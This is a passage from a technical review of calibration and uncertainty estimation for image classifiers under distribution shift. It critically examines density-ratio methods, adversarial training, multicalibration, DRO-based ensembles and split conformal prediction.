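| 20–40% | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.004 |
| 40–60% | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.001 |
| 60–80% | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| 80–100% | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.002 |

The improvement is very large, but the lowest figures are hard to take at face value. Even a perfectly calibrated network that was 80% confident of every answer would have an ECE of about 0.003 on 10,000 images by chance. Each row covers only some of the 10,000 images in the standard ImageNetV2 test set, so the ECE expected by chance would be higher. An independent replication would be valuable.

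More reliable confidence can also help a network adapt to new data. In self-training, a network labels new images and adds its most confident answers to the training set, so training can reinforce its confident mistakes. Self-training with the density-ratio method reached 83.8% accuracy on VisDA2017, compared with 78.1% for an earlier self-training method. When both started from a stronger pretrained network, the accuracies were 85.3% and 84.2%.

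### When the density ratio is wrong

Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the jointly trained ratio is not guaranteed to match the true one, and report that their estimates generally stayed between 0.1 and 10. In the self-training experiment, they also tried fixing every ratio at 1, which amounts to using no ratio. This did no harm, but accuracy and calibration improved only when they used both the learned ratio and the setting r. The experiment did not test the effect of a badly wrong ratio.

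Under the formula, the predictions are sensitive to errors in the estimated ratio. For the image with logits of 2 and 0, the true ratio of 0.25 gives an adjusted confidence of 0.62. An estimate of 0.1 would lower the confidence to 0.55, an estimate of 1 would raise it to 0.88, and an estimate of 10 would make the network almost certain.

Even a correct ratio can lead to poor calibration. Suppose hospital B prints a marker on every X-ray and hospital A never does. The two hospitals' images are then easy to tell apart, so the ratio is close to zero for every image from hospital B. The confidence falls towards 0.5, even if the marker does not affect the diagnosis and 90% of the predictions are right.

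The method fails in the opposite way under concept shift. The labelling rule changes but the images don't, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the network's confidence stays the same. If the ERM network already gives the right probability for a rare type of image, multiplying its logits by 0.25 makes it underconfident. The ratio measures how common an image was in training, which is only a rough guide to how well the network has learned to classify it.

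### What adversarial training does to confidence

In adversarial training, the adversary changes the image but not the label, so the maximum-entropy argument does not apply directly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, point out that standard adversarial training enforces high confidence, because the network has to give the correct label a high probability at every point within the permitted distance ε of a training image.

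Confidence can still fall if the network cannot meet this demand. Stutz and colleagues analyse a problem with only two possible inputs, which are exactly ε apart and have different labels. One input makes up 70% of the data. ERM can separate them perfectly. In adversarial training, each input can move to the other's position, so both labels occur at both positions. The network then does best by assigning the more common label a probability of 0.7 for both inputs. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

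*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The robust networks were consistently less confident in their wrong answers, both on the original images and under attack. Under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, many ordinary networks were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

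Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers, which is a weaker test than calibration. If a network with 90% accuracy lowered its confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 on every image, it would improve on this measure by 0.3 but become worse calibrated. The researchers acknowledge that the robust networks were not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

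Their ECE figures for CIFAR-10 seem to contradict this, but are less credible than the comparison of confidence in wrong answers. The average ECE on clean images was 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. Overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, because confidence cannot exceed 1. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that got 8.6% of the test images wrong, and measured an ECE of only 0.025 for another. An average of 0.67 is therefore implausible for overconfident networks with normal accuracy, and probably reflects a different calculation.

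The robust networks' lower confidence did not make errors easier to find on ordinary data. On clean CIFAR images, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well for robust and ordinary networks, and on clean ImageNet photographs the ordinary network did best. The robust networks had a clear advantage under PGD, the kind of attack most of them were trained on. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that the two types detect errors equally well on clean images, common corruptions and Squares, an attack that makes random changes without using gradients. They suspect that the robust networks overfit the attacks used in training.

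The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some of the robust networks were trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts did not have. Architecture affected the results as well. The best combination of high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones came from two networks, one with learnable activation functions and another with an improved method of downsampling its feature maps.

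### Teaching the network to doubt altered images

Stutz and colleagues want the network to recognise attacks by its own low confidence, so they change the target label. The training attack looks for the altered image with the highest confidence in any wrong label. If it has moved the image by δ, the target with K classes is

s × correct label + (1 − s) × (1/K for every class), where s = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ

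For an unaltered image, the target probability of the correct class is 1. When the alteration reaches the limit ε, every class has the same target probability. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the correct class falls to 0.41 at a tenth of the limit and to about 0.10 at half the limit. Each batch contains equal numbers of clean and altered images, so training still favours confident predictions on clean ones.

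In use, the system rejects any image for which the network's confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Standard adversarial training does not constrain the network's predictions on images perturbed by slightly more than ε, where attacks often succeed. A uniform prediction is easier to extend to such images than a confident one. Stutz and colleagues report that training on one kind of attack improved robustness to larger perturbations, other kinds of attack and corrupted images.

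The new target also solves their two-input problem. When the 70% input moves to the position of the 30% input, its target is split evenly between the two labels. The clean label of the 30% input then determines the prediction, and the error falls to zero. This works as long as s at distance ε is below 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43.

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training uses low confidence as a warning that an image may have been altered. Despite its name, it does not aim for calibration in the usual sense, where confidence matches how often the network is right. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a network that recognises it with a confidence of 0.10 is severely underconfident. On clean images, Qin and colleagues measured an ECE of 2.4% for this method on CIFAR-10, almost the same as for ERM, and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.1% for ERM.

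### Vulnerable images and softer labels

Qin and colleagues used adversarial attacks to identify predictions that deserve less confidence. They computed the smallest perturbation that changed each test image's predicted label, then divided the images into ten equal groups by perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the network was overconfident in every group. The gap between confidence and accuracy was generally largest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest, although the easiest group on ImageNet was relatively well calibrated. Predictions for easily attacked images also varied more between networks trained from different random starts.

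Their method softens the training labels of vulnerable images more than those of robust ones. It divides both the training images and a set of validation images into ten groups by vulnerability. After every epoch, it updates the target probability of the correct label in each group:

new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The method measures confidence and accuracy on the validation images in the same group, and α is a step size. If confidence is 0.8, accuracy is 0.6 and α = 0.05, a target of 1 becomes 0.99. The target keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy. The method uses attacks to sort the images but trains the network only on unaltered ones, so it is not adversarial training.

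The table gives the ECE in per cent. The corrupted sets are CIFAR-10-C, described earlier, and similar versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.5 | 6.1 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8 | 4.3 | Not reported | 14.0 | Not reported |
| Label smoothing | 1.1 | 2.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
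| Smoothing by vulnerability | 0.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 13.2 | 6.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.9 | 2.2 | 6.5 | Not reported | 4.2 |

Smoothing by vulnerability was better than uniform smoothing in every column, so sorting the images helps. On corrupted CIFAR-10, a single network matched the calibration of an ensemble of five, but the ensemble was clearly better on corrupted ImageNet. Fitting the softened labels to the average prediction of an ensemble lowered the ECE further, to 4.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4.0% on corrupted ImageNet.

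The advantage over temperature scaling is less certain. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the method was only 0.8 points better, even though it repeated the attacks throughout training. A version that needs much less computation, which attacks an ordinary network once in advance, had an ECE of 14.2%, slightly worse than temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues did not include this method in their larger tests in 2025, but they found that the benefit of ordinary label smoothing did not consistently remain after recalibration.

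The method also helped detect unfamiliar images. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to pick out images from CIFAR-100, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.885, compared with 0.832 for label smoothing and 0.821 for Mixup.

*What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) applies a related idea to altered training images, softening each image's label more the further the image is from its original. It reports gains in accuracy, calibration and adversarial robustness.

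### Calibration at every hospital at once

Another approach makes calibration the robust objective. Suppose a network gives the same number of patients at each of two hospitals a 0.9 probability of disease, and 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. The network is calibrated on the combined data but not at either hospital. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, argue that such a difference suggests the network is relying on a feature whose relationship to disease varies between hospitals, such as a mark that technicians add to X-rays.

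They call a classifier f calibrated on a set of training domains if, for every domain e and every value v that f gives there,

E[y | f(x) = v, domain e] = v

The definition already gives some protection against shift. If, at every training hospital, 90% of patients with a prediction of 0.9 are ill, the same is true of any mixture of those hospitals. Group DRO covers the same mixtures when each hospital is a group.

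Wald and colleagues first prove a link between calibration and invariance. A classifier is invariant if patients with the same output are equally likely to be ill at every training hospital. At each hospital, for example, 80% of patients with an output of 0.9 might be ill. A single correction to an invariant classifier's outputs calibrates it at all the training hospitals without raising its mean squared error at any of them. Conversely, any classifier that is calibrated at every training hospital is invariant.

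To show when this extends to a new hospital, they assume that the features follow Gaussian distributions and that the overall share of ill patients is the same at every hospital. Some features have the same relation to the disease everywhere. The other d features are spurious, meaning that their relation to the disease changes between hospitals. They prove that if a linear classifier is calibrated at more than 2d training hospitals, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero and is therefore calibrated at any new hospital of this kind. The training hospitals must also differ enough from one another, a condition that holds except on a set of measure zero.

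A second theorem covers linear regression with c features that cause the outcome and d spurious features that result from it. The distribution of the causes can differ between hospitals. If the number of training hospitals exceeds both c + 2 and d, then, again under mild conditions, a regressor calibrated at all of them must use the true weights for the causes and ignore the spurious features.

These theorems have several limits:

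- They cover linear models of Gaussian data, not deep networks.
- Three hospitals are enough for only one spurious feature in the classification theorem, and ten features would need 21 hospitals.
- They require exact calibration, which a finite sample can only approximate.
- They exclude hidden variables and concept shift.
- They do not guarantee accuracy. If 30% of patients are ill at every hospital, a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.3 is calibrated everywhere and useless for diagnosis.

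Wald and colleagues therefore combine calibration with an ordinary training loss. They propose three methods: choosing the network with the lowest average ECE across the training domains, using a robust form of isotonic regression to correct a network's outputs after training, or penalising miscalibration in each domain during training. They report significantly better performance on unseen domains in four data sets from WILDS and in Colored MNIST, where colour is a misleading clue to the digit.

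### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness, extends calibration to many overlapping groups within one population, such as bedside patients, women and people over 70. More generally, take a class C of functions c(x). A predictor f is multicalibrated if, among examples from P with f(x) = v, the average of

c(x) × (y − f(x))

is zero for every c in C and every value v. For a group, c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it.

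A short calculation shows why this helps under covariate shift. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the weight that turns hospital A's distribution into hospital B's. For the examples with f(x) = v, the total error at hospital B is

E_Q[y − f(x); f(x) = v] = E_P[w(x)(y − f(x)); f(x) = v]

where the condition after the semicolon means that only those examples count. If w belongs to C, the right-hand side is zero, so f is calibrated at hospital B. The predictor needs no images from hospital B, and it works for every hospital whose weight function is in the class. The density-ratio method, by contrast, adjusts the network to one particular hospital.

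Suppose 5% of the X-rays with a prediction of 0.3 at hospital A are bedside images. If 50% of those bedside patients and 29% of the others are ill, about 30% of all these patients are ill, so the prediction is calibrated. If the bedside share rises to 40% at hospital B, about 37% are ill there and 0.3 is too low. A predictor that is multicalibrated for the two groups avoids this error, because 30% of the patients with a prediction of 0.3 would be ill in each group, whatever the mix.

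The guarantee fails if w is not in the class or close to a function in it. A class that includes only bedside and standard images does not protect against an increase in the number of children. As with other methods based on reweighting, the guarantee also fails under concept shift and for a new scanner whose images never occur at hospital A.

A richer class protects against more shifts but needs more data. With 50,000 X-rays, a group that makes up 1% of patients has 500. If the predictions for these patients are spread evenly over ten values, each value has only 50 patients. When the true frequency of disease is 30%, the observed frequency among 50 patients has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so 50 patients are too few to check calibration at that value precisely.

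## What is gained by training ensemble members for different degrees of shift?

Ensembles whose members are trained for different degrees of shift have detected unfamiliar images slightly better than ordinary ensembles, and in one set of experiments they were much better calibrated. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the assumed shifts.

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all minimise the same average loss, so they disagree only because of randomness in training. If each member trains against a different ambiguity set, its prediction also depends on the size of the shift it was trained for. Disagreement can then show that a prediction is reliable only if the new data resemble the training data.

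In the earlier example of the printed marker, five ordinary networks all gave a healthy patient a 95% probability of disease. Suppose hospital A also has a few marked X-rays of healthy patients. These have high losses, so a network trained with more weight on them may learn to rely less on the marker and predict 40% for this patient. The doctor would then see that the networks disagree and could take this as a warning. This works only if hospital A has such X-rays and the extra weight changes what the network learns. The results of Zhai and colleagues suggest that the extra weight may not change this when a network fits every training example.

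### The adversarial term in the original recipe

The original deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues could already prepare each member for a small shift. For each training input x, the optional adversarial step moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y))

The network then trains on the sum of the losses at x and x′. The suggested ε is 1% of the input range, or about 2.5 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Most of the adversarial training experiments above use 8 levels. Like other adversarial training, this discourages the loss from changing steeply around the training images.

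Every member uses the same ε, so this term does not train the members for different degrees of shift. Later work often omits the term, as Wang, Faza and colleagues do in their description of deep ensembles.

### Sparse subnetworks with different radii

In *Distributionally Robust Ensemble of Lottery Tickets Towards Calibrated Sparse Network Training*, Sapkota, Wang and colleagues (2023) give each member its own radius. The members are sparse subnetworks, which use a small share of a larger network's weights. The Edge-Popup algorithm finds them while keeping the weights at their random starting values. It trains a score for each weight and makes predictions with only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Three subnetworks that each use 3% of the weights have a total density of 9%.

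One subnetwork trains by ERM. The other two use KL DRO, which weights an example with loss ℓᵢ in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/λ), so a smaller λ corresponds to a larger radius. The ERM subnetwork should learn the common patterns but become overconfident, while the subnetworks with larger radii should learn more from difficult examples and make more cautious predictions. The ensemble averages their logits and then applies the softmax.

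Sapkota and colleagues also tried AdaBoost, an older method that trains each new member mainly on the examples earlier members got wrong. The first subnetwork fitted most of the training data, so the later ones learned mainly from rare or mislabelled examples and did badly. With DRO, every subnetwork starts from the full training distribution.

The table gives results on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version for subnetworks of a 101-layer network, at a density of 9%. All figures are percentages.

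| Method | Clean images: accuracy, ECE | Corrupted images: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One sparse network | 75.05, 14.62 | 52.18, 30.60 |
| Ordinary sparse ensemble | 75.69, 9.02 | 54.74, 24.22 |
| AdaBoost ensemble | 75.15, 22.96 | 51.36, 38.45 |
| DRO ensemble | 74.68, 1.20 | 54.11, 14.28 |

The DRO ensemble has by far the lowest ECE in both columns, although 14.28% is still a large error. Its accuracy is 1.0 point below that of the ordinary ensemble on clean images and 0.6 points below on corrupted ones.

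At a density of 15%, the method also helped somewhat on Waterbirds. On images whose background suggests the wrong bird, it raised accuracy from 64.2% to 66.3% and lowered ECE from 24.9% to 20.0%. The ensemble was therefore still badly overconfident on these images.

In another test, the task was to detect pictures of house numbers among CIFAR images. The ensemble had a higher F-score, which combines precision and recall, than the other methods at various confidence thresholds. However, a fixed threshold favours networks whose confidence falls in a suitable range, and recalibration could move another method's confidence into that range. AUROC would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on a fixed threshold.

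### What the theorem proves

Sapkota and colleagues support their method with a theorem about a simplified model of images. Each class has two main features, such as the headlights and tyres of a car, and a small number of training images show only one of them. These images also contain distracting features, which a network trained with ERM may memorise to fit the labels. Suppose a new image of a car shows only the headlights, along with a memorised feature typical of another class, k. According to the theorem, a network trained with DRO gives class k a lower probability than one trained with ERM.

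This is a much weaker property than calibration. The theorem does not quantify the reduction, and it does not cover correct predictions or the average of several subnetworks. A network that is severely underconfident in all its predictions could satisfy it. Sapkota and colleagues also acknowledge that class k may still have the highest probability, so accuracy need not improve.

The proof also has a gap. It derives an upper bound on how strongly the network's weights can respond to the rare main feature after a training step. Because this bound is higher for DRO, the proof concludes that the response itself is stronger. But a higher upper bound does not imply a stronger response. The proof then assumes, without justification, that the response of class k to the memorised feature becomes weaker. The theorem therefore offers a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for better calibration comes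 from the experiments.

### Would temperature scaling have done as well?

Sapkota and colleagues did not recalibrate the ordinary ensemble, the most relevant baseline. They applied temperature scaling only to a single sparse network and tested it only on clean images. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the network's ECE from 15.56% to 1.72%, close to the DRO ensemble's 1.20%. The recalibrated network was less accurate, at 73.1%, partly because they held out 20% of the training data to fit the temperature.

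Averaging the members of the ordinary ensemble and then fitting one temperature might therefore have removed most of its calibration error on clean images. The effect on corrupted images is harder to predict, but temperature scaling removed part of the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 in Qin and colleagues' experiments, so it would probably have narrowed the gap between 24.22% and 14.28% here.

The individual subnetworks suggest that combining different radii contributed little to calibration on clean images:

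| Subnetwork or ensemble | λ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork 1 (ERM) | Infinite | 68.22 | 14.35 |
| Subnetwork 2 | 50 | 69.03 | 1.39 |
| Subnetwork 3 | 500 | 72.86 | 11.96 |
| DRO ensemble | – | 74.68 | 1.20 |

Subnetwork 2 alone was almost as well calibrated as the whole ensemble. Averaging helped more with subnetworks of a 152-layer network, where the ECE was 3.39% for the best-calibrated subnetwork and 2.09% for the ensemble.

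The λ values are hard to reconcile with the method. Sapkota and colleagues describe the radius as growing from the first subnetwork to the third, but a λ of 500 gives a smaller radius than a λ of 50. Both values also reweight the examples only slightly. At λ = 50, an example with a loss of 5 gets 1.11 times the weight of one with zero loss, and at λ = 500 it gets 1.01 times. In the ideal case from the previous section, λ = 50 has the same effect as a temperature of 1.02, which would lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.896. A change this small cannot explain a fall in ECE from 14.35% to 1.39%. Either the experiments used other values, or something besides this reweighting produced most of the gain.

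DRO also did little for ensembles of full networks. On CIFAR-100, it lowered their ECE from 9.11% to 8.23% with 101-layer networks and from 9.01% to 7.57% with 152-layer networks, while accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. Sapkota and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difficulty of making networks with identical connections differ. Full networks also fit their training data almost perfectly, which may contribute.

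### Members that train on the highest losses

CreDRO, the method of Wang, Faza and colleagues, uses full networks and a different CVaR level for each member. Member i of M trains on the highest-loss fraction αᵢ of each batch:

αᵢ = a + (1 − a)(i − 1)/(M − 1)

The floor a sets the largest shift that any member is trained for. With five members, a floor of 0.5 and batches of 128 examples, the members train on the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 examples with the highest losses in each batch. The last member uses the whole batch, so it trains by ERM. Sorting the losses made training about 5% slower than for an ordinary ensemble.

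CreDRO then turns the members' predictions into a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions, instead of averaging them. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member assigns. The set, which Wang, Faza and colleagues call a box credal set, contains every distribution whose class probabilities all lie within these limits.

Suppose two members assign three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The limits are 0.3 to 0.7 for the first class, 0.2 to 0.4 for the second and 0.1 to 0.3 for the third. The box includes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), for example, although no weighted average of the two predictions gives it. The uncertainty score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set:

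score = max H(p) − min H(p), over all p in the set

The highest entropy is 1.58 bits, at (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), and the lowest is 1.16 bits, at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The score is therefore 0.42 bits, while the mutual information of the same predictions is 0.12 bits.

The entropy gap is much more sensitive to one outlying member than mutual information is. If four networks give the patient with the printed marker a 0.95 probability of disease and the fifth gives 0.4, the mutual information is 0.21 bits and the entropy gap is 0.71 bits. With nine networks at 0.95 and one at 0.4, the mutual information falls to 0.13 bits, but the entropy gap stays the same. This sensitivity is useful when only a few members may have been trained for the shift that occurs. But one badly trained member can also widen the set, and adding members can never narrow it. The average entropy gap on familiar CIFAR-10 images rose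 from 0.20 with five members to 0.33 with twenty.

A wide set can also have a small entropy gap. With two classes, a probability of disease between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a gap of only 0.03 bits, because the entropy is close to 1 bit throughout. The narrower interval between 0.9 and 1 gives a gap of 0.47 bits. Wang, Faza and colleagues therefore use the width of the interval for two-class problems.

With more classes, finding the highest and lowest entropy requires numerical optimisation. On the CIFAR-10 test images, running the networks took 1.9 seconds and computing the scores took 116 seconds.

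### What each part adds

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, proposed a wrapper that converts the predictions of an existing ordinary ensemble into a credal set. This makes it possible to separate the effect of DRO from that of the credal set. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of ensembles of five 18-layer networks at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those in five other collections.

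| Method | House numbers | Scenes | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 92.4 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.7 | 90.2 |
| DRO alone | 95.3 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 91.6 |
| Credal set alone | 93.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 |
| Both (CreDRO), floor of 0.5 | 96.6 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 | 92.9 |
| Both (CreDRO), floor of 0.9 | 96.1 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 95.1 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

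DRO adds about 1.4 points on average and the credal set adds about 1.3, whether or not the other is present, for a combined gain of 2.7 points. CreDRO with five members also beats an ordinary ensemble of twenty, which has a mean of 91.4.

The gain from the credal set is more trustworthy than the gain from DRO, because it can come from the same networks with no change in training. The gain from DRO involves differently trained networks, which may differ in more than DRO. In a run with twenty members, CreDRO's members had accuracies of 95.2% to 95.6% on CIFAR-10, while those of the ordinary ensemble had 94.1% to 94.5%. Wang, Faza and colleagues credit DRO for the improvement, but DRO cannot explain why CreDRO's twentieth member, which trains by ERM, also did better than the ordinary networks, with an accuracy of 95.6%.

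The cause could be some other difference in the training code or settings. More accurate networks may also detect unfamiliar images better, so the same difference could account for part of the 1.4 points.

### Does the assumed shift matter?

The results for different floors raise a similar doubt. With a floor of 0.9, the five members train on the 115, 118, 121, 124 and 128 examples with the highest losses. Even the member trained for the largest shift leaves out only 13 examples, compared with 64 at a floor of 0.5, yet the mean AUROC is only 0.1 points lower than at 0.5.

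At a floor of 1, all members train by ERM, so CreDRO becomes an ordinary ensemble with a credal set. Its mean should be 91.5 if the two methods share the same training setup. Ignoring up to 10% of each batch would then add 1.3 points, and ignoring up to 50% would add almost nothing more. This is possible, but it would be unexpected if a wider range of assumed shifts made disagreement more informative.

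Wang, Faza and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the members covering several levels, which makes the choice of floor matter less. This explanation is unconvincing at a floor of 0.9, where all the levels lie between 0.9 and 1. A simpler explanation is that the ignored examples would have little effect on training anyway. Once a network classifies most of its training images confidently, the examples with the lowest losses have gradients close to zero. Leaving them out hardly changes the direction of the update, although dividing by fewer examples makes each step larger.

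Running the same code with a floor of 1 would help to show whether the gain comes from the assumed shift. A mean AUROC close to 92.8 would mean that it does not.

It is also unclear whether larger assumed shifts widen the credal sets. The paper's text reports wider sets for lower floors, but the plot's caption states the opposite. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the probability intervals averaged 0.018 in width with CreDRO and 0.021 with the credal wrapper. The assumed shifts therefore did not increase disagreement on these images, though detection depends on how much more the members disagree on unfamiliar ones.

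### Wrong labels and a random control

Wrong labels are a known weakness of CVaR, so they should be a hard test for CreDRO. If 20% of labels are wrong, a batch of 128 examples contains about 26 wrong labels. The ensemble member trained for the largest shift uses only 64 of those examples, and all 26 wrong labels could be among them, making up about 40%.

Wang, Faza and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. They included a control that gives extra weight to randomly chosen examples instead of those with the highest losses. The table gives AUROC in per cent for two of the collections.

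| Method | 10% noise: house numbers, CIFAR-100 | 20% noise: house numbers, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random reweighting | 88.7, 84.9 | 83.8, 78.9 |
| Credal set alone | 87.4, 86.2 | 83.7, 81.7 |
| CreDRO | 92.2, 87.1 | 88.9, 83.6 |

CreDRO did best, so its advantage here does not come simply from reweighting. But the random control is easy to beat, since it did worse than the credal set alone on CIFAR-100.

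At 20% label noise, the comparison with the credal set alone is more informative than the one on clean labels, because the ERM networks in the two ensembles had similar accuracies. CreDRO's ERM member reached 83.8%, and the ordinary members averaged 84.4%. CreDRO still had a higher AUROC, by 5.2 points on house numbers and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. This is the paper's best evidence that choosing examples by their loss improves detection, but it does not show that the high-loss examples represent a future shift.

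At 20% noise, the most cautious member was also more accurate than the ERM member (85.4% against 83.8%), the opposite of what one would expect. Wang, Faza and colleagues suggest that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, so they are unlikely to dominate the selection from one epoch to the next. Counting how many of the selected examples are mislabelled would test this directly.

### Corrupted images and new scanners

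Wang, Faza and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty score separates corrupted images from clean ones. Averaged over 15 runs, CreDRO separated them better than DRO alone on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The scores on CIFAR-100 did not rise steadily with corruption severity. The test does not show whether the score identifies the images the network misclassifies.

A test on Camelyon17, a collection of breast lymph node images, comes closer to this. The networks were trained to recognise tumour tissue on about 383,000 small images from three medical centres that used the same make of scanner. The test set had about 256,000 images from two other centres with different scanners. The researchers rejected the images with the highest uncertainty first and measured accuracy on the rest.

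CreDRO had a larger area under the resulting accuracy curve than an ordinary ensemble. It also did better on the share of the original errors that rejection removed, a measure that reduces the advantage of a more accurate network. For example, this share is 0.5 if rejection raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. The improvement is encouraging because the shift is real and the measure reflects how a hospital might use the score. However, the test did not include DRO alone or the credal set alone, so it does not show which part of the method helped.

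### When each network predicts an interval

*Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier combination of DRO and credal sets. Each network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. The lower probabilities are trained on the highest losses in the batch, and the upper ones by ERM. A single network can therefore express uncertainty about shift through the width of its intervals. All members use the same CVaR level, so they still differ only through random variation in training.

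In five comparisons on the conference poster, credal deep ensembles scored 1.2 to 7.0 AUROC points higher than ordinary ensembles. The paper also claims higher accuracy and lower ECE, but Gillis and Trappenberg describe performance on familiar data as comparable.

According to *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), Löhr and co-authors reimplemented the method because the official code was available only for TensorFlow. Wang, Faza and colleagues used this version in their comparison. With five members, it had a mean AUROC of 91.1, which was 1.0 point above the ordinary ensemble but 0.4 below the credal wrapper. This is only a partial replication, because the networks and data differ from those in the original study and some of the original researchers took part.

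The rewritten version also produced very narrow intervals, averaging 0.0009 wide on familiar CIFAR-10 images, less than a twentieth of the credal wrapper's average. On Camelyon17, rejecting more of the images that credal deep ensembles rated as uncertain lowered accuracy on the rest, so the method sometimes gave its lowest uncertainty to images it misclassified. Training one output against a worst case and another by ERM evidently does not guarantee that the gap between them measures shift.

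### Moving the weights instead of the data

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness*, take the worst case over networks instead of over data. They treat an ensemble as a distribution that gives each of its M sets of weights probability 1/M. The adversary may change this distribution within a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, where the distance is how far the weights move. Training minimises the highest average training loss that the adversary can reach. For each member, the algorithm repeats three steps:

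1. Make several copies of the network and, for each copy, split the batch into two random halves.
2. Move the copy's weights by ρ in the direction that raises the loss on one half, then by ρ again using the other half, and add a little random noise after each move.
3. Average the gradients at the moved copies and use the result to update the original network.

For a single network, a version of this problem reduces to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a popular method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Suppose two solutions have the same training loss, but moving the weights by a distance d raises the loss by 5d² for one and 0.5d² for the other. Within a distance of ρ = 0.1, the worst-case increase is 0.05 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so minimising the worst-case loss selects the second.

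Robustness to changes in the weights covers some data shifts. If a linear classifier with weights w receives images that a new scanner has darkened by 10%, its scores change exactly as if its weights had shrunk by 10%. A ball around w with a radius of at least 0.1‖w‖ includes this change. But no change in the weights can reproduce an increase in the share of bedside patients, because the adversary's loss is always computed on the original training data. For a deep network, the radius also doesn't translate simply into a size of data shift.

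Nguyen and colleagues report that their ensemble is more accurate and gives better uncertainty estimates than their baselines. All its members use the same ρ, and no term in the loss promotes differences between them. Their disagreement comes from random starts, batch splits and noise, so unlike CreDRO, the method is not designed to make disagreement reflect different degrees of shift.

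## Can prediction sets keep their promised coverage when the data shift?

Conformal prediction turns a network's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage. The ordinary guarantee holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Robust versions extend it to shifted data by making the sets larger, but the user must specify in advance how large the shift can be.

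These prediction sets contain labels, unlike the credal sets in the previous section, which contain probability distributions. When the model is uncertain about an X-ray, the doctor might receive a set containing both "no finding" and "diseased".

### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and some labelled examples that played no part in its training. For a coverage of 80%, it has three steps:

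1. Give each of the n calibration examples a score that is high when the model fits the correct label badly, such as 1 minus that label's predicted probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose 19 calibration X-rays from hospital A have these scores:

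0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.72, 0.88

Here k = 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the threshold is 0.52. If the network gives a new patient a 0.65 probability of "no finding", that label scores 0.35 and the other scores 0.65, so the set contains only "no finding". With two classes and a threshold of at least 0.5, the set contains both labels whenever the network's confidence is at or below the threshold.

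The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 20 examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. That score is at or below the 16th calibration score if its rank is 16 or lower, which has probability 16/20. The argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, although a less accurate one produces larger sets.

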